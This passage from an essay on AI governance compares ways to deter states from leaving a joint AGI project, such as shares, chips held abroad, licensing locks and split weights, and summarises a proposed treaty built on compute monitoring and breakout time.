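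The earlier estimates of the gain from leaving already assumed that a leaver would lose its stake, so the partners could not count the shares again as an extra deposit. On the commercial estimate, China would gain about $0.2 trillion by leaving a project in which it held 10 per cent, or about $0.5 trillion if it kept its shares and they held their value. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so members could dispute whether a leaver forfeits its shares. Members must also replace the treaty by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first, so they might renegotiate the terms just when leaving had become most attractive.

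Wide private ownership might deter leaders more than public ownership, because the rich and powerful people around them would object if their own shares were at stake. Bostrom compares this with multinational companies that take on prominent local families as co-investors in countries with uncertain legal protection. The companies do this to guard against expropriation, but similar private stakes could also discourage a government from leaving a project. But governments might find it hard to justify confiscating the savings of citizens who had no say in the decision.

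Shares would restrain foreign members better than the host country. If the company were American, the United States could change the law that defined who owned it. In return, its partners could seize the data centres on their own soil, which Bostrom mentions as a last resort. He also accepts that even heavily invested rivals might build their own AI for fear of depending on American technology.

### Security without a deposit

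In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricts research. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

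The main enforcement tools listed are export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt an offender's AI development. A deposit is not among them. Members also have a reason to comply because they may keep using their chips for permitted work as long as inspectors can monitor the chips.

Their approach relies on what they call breakout time, the time a group would need to build superintelligence once it started trying. The longer the breakout time, the more time others have to stop the group, and the less a state can expect to gain by cheating. Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen breakout time further, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be worthwhile, because they think inspectors can track the chips and verify their use.

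Sanctions might restrain a small country, but they would be a weaker threat against the United States or China, which would lead the coalition. Between those two, the agreement would depend on how quickly each could detect cheating and respond. A joint AI project could copy the inspections, but it would gradually lose the benefit of a long breakout time, because each advance it made would shorten that time for a departing member.

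### Comparing the assets

A good hostage is valuable to the giver, useless to the holder, hard to replace and hard to retake. The table applies these tests to the assets discussed here, with cash for comparison.

| Asset | Dear to the giver? | Useless to the holder? | Hard to replace? | Hard to retake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Less so as its economy grows | No | No, for a state that AI has enriched | Yes, if a custodian abroad holds it and can resist pressure |
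| Chips abroad | Yes, while computing power is scarce | Only if the owner can lock or destroy them | Yes, until chip production catches up | Only if the host can disable them in time |
| Chips at home that need foreign licences | Yes | Yes, since the licence holders never have the chips | Yes, until the state gets unlocked chips | The owner already has them, so everything depends on the lock |
| Historical treasures | To the public, but perhaps not to its leaders | Largely | Impossible | Doubtful, since few custodians would destroy them |
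| Access to split weights | Yes, until the state can train a better model | No, because the other members can still use the model | Hard for a small state, easier for the United States | No, if the state has secretly copied them |
| Shares in the project | Yes, and more so as the project succeeds | Only if the custodian cancels them, and even then the other owners gain | Yes, unless the state can build a rival company | Yes, except for the host country |

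No asset passes every test. The assets that matter most to a state building frontier AI are also the ones its partners would most like to keep. Combining two of the proposals would ease this conflict by placing chips abroad and requiring regular licences from their owner to run them. The host could then withhold the chips from a state that left the agreement, but could not use them itself unless it could break the licensing lock.

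The hardest choice would be how many chips to keep in the United States. Forethought gives the country half of the project's compute because it might otherwise refuse to join. Moving more chips abroad would make quitting the project less attractive to the United States, but would also expose it more if a partner broke the agreement. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up sovereignty in this way, and that it is far from obvious that it should.
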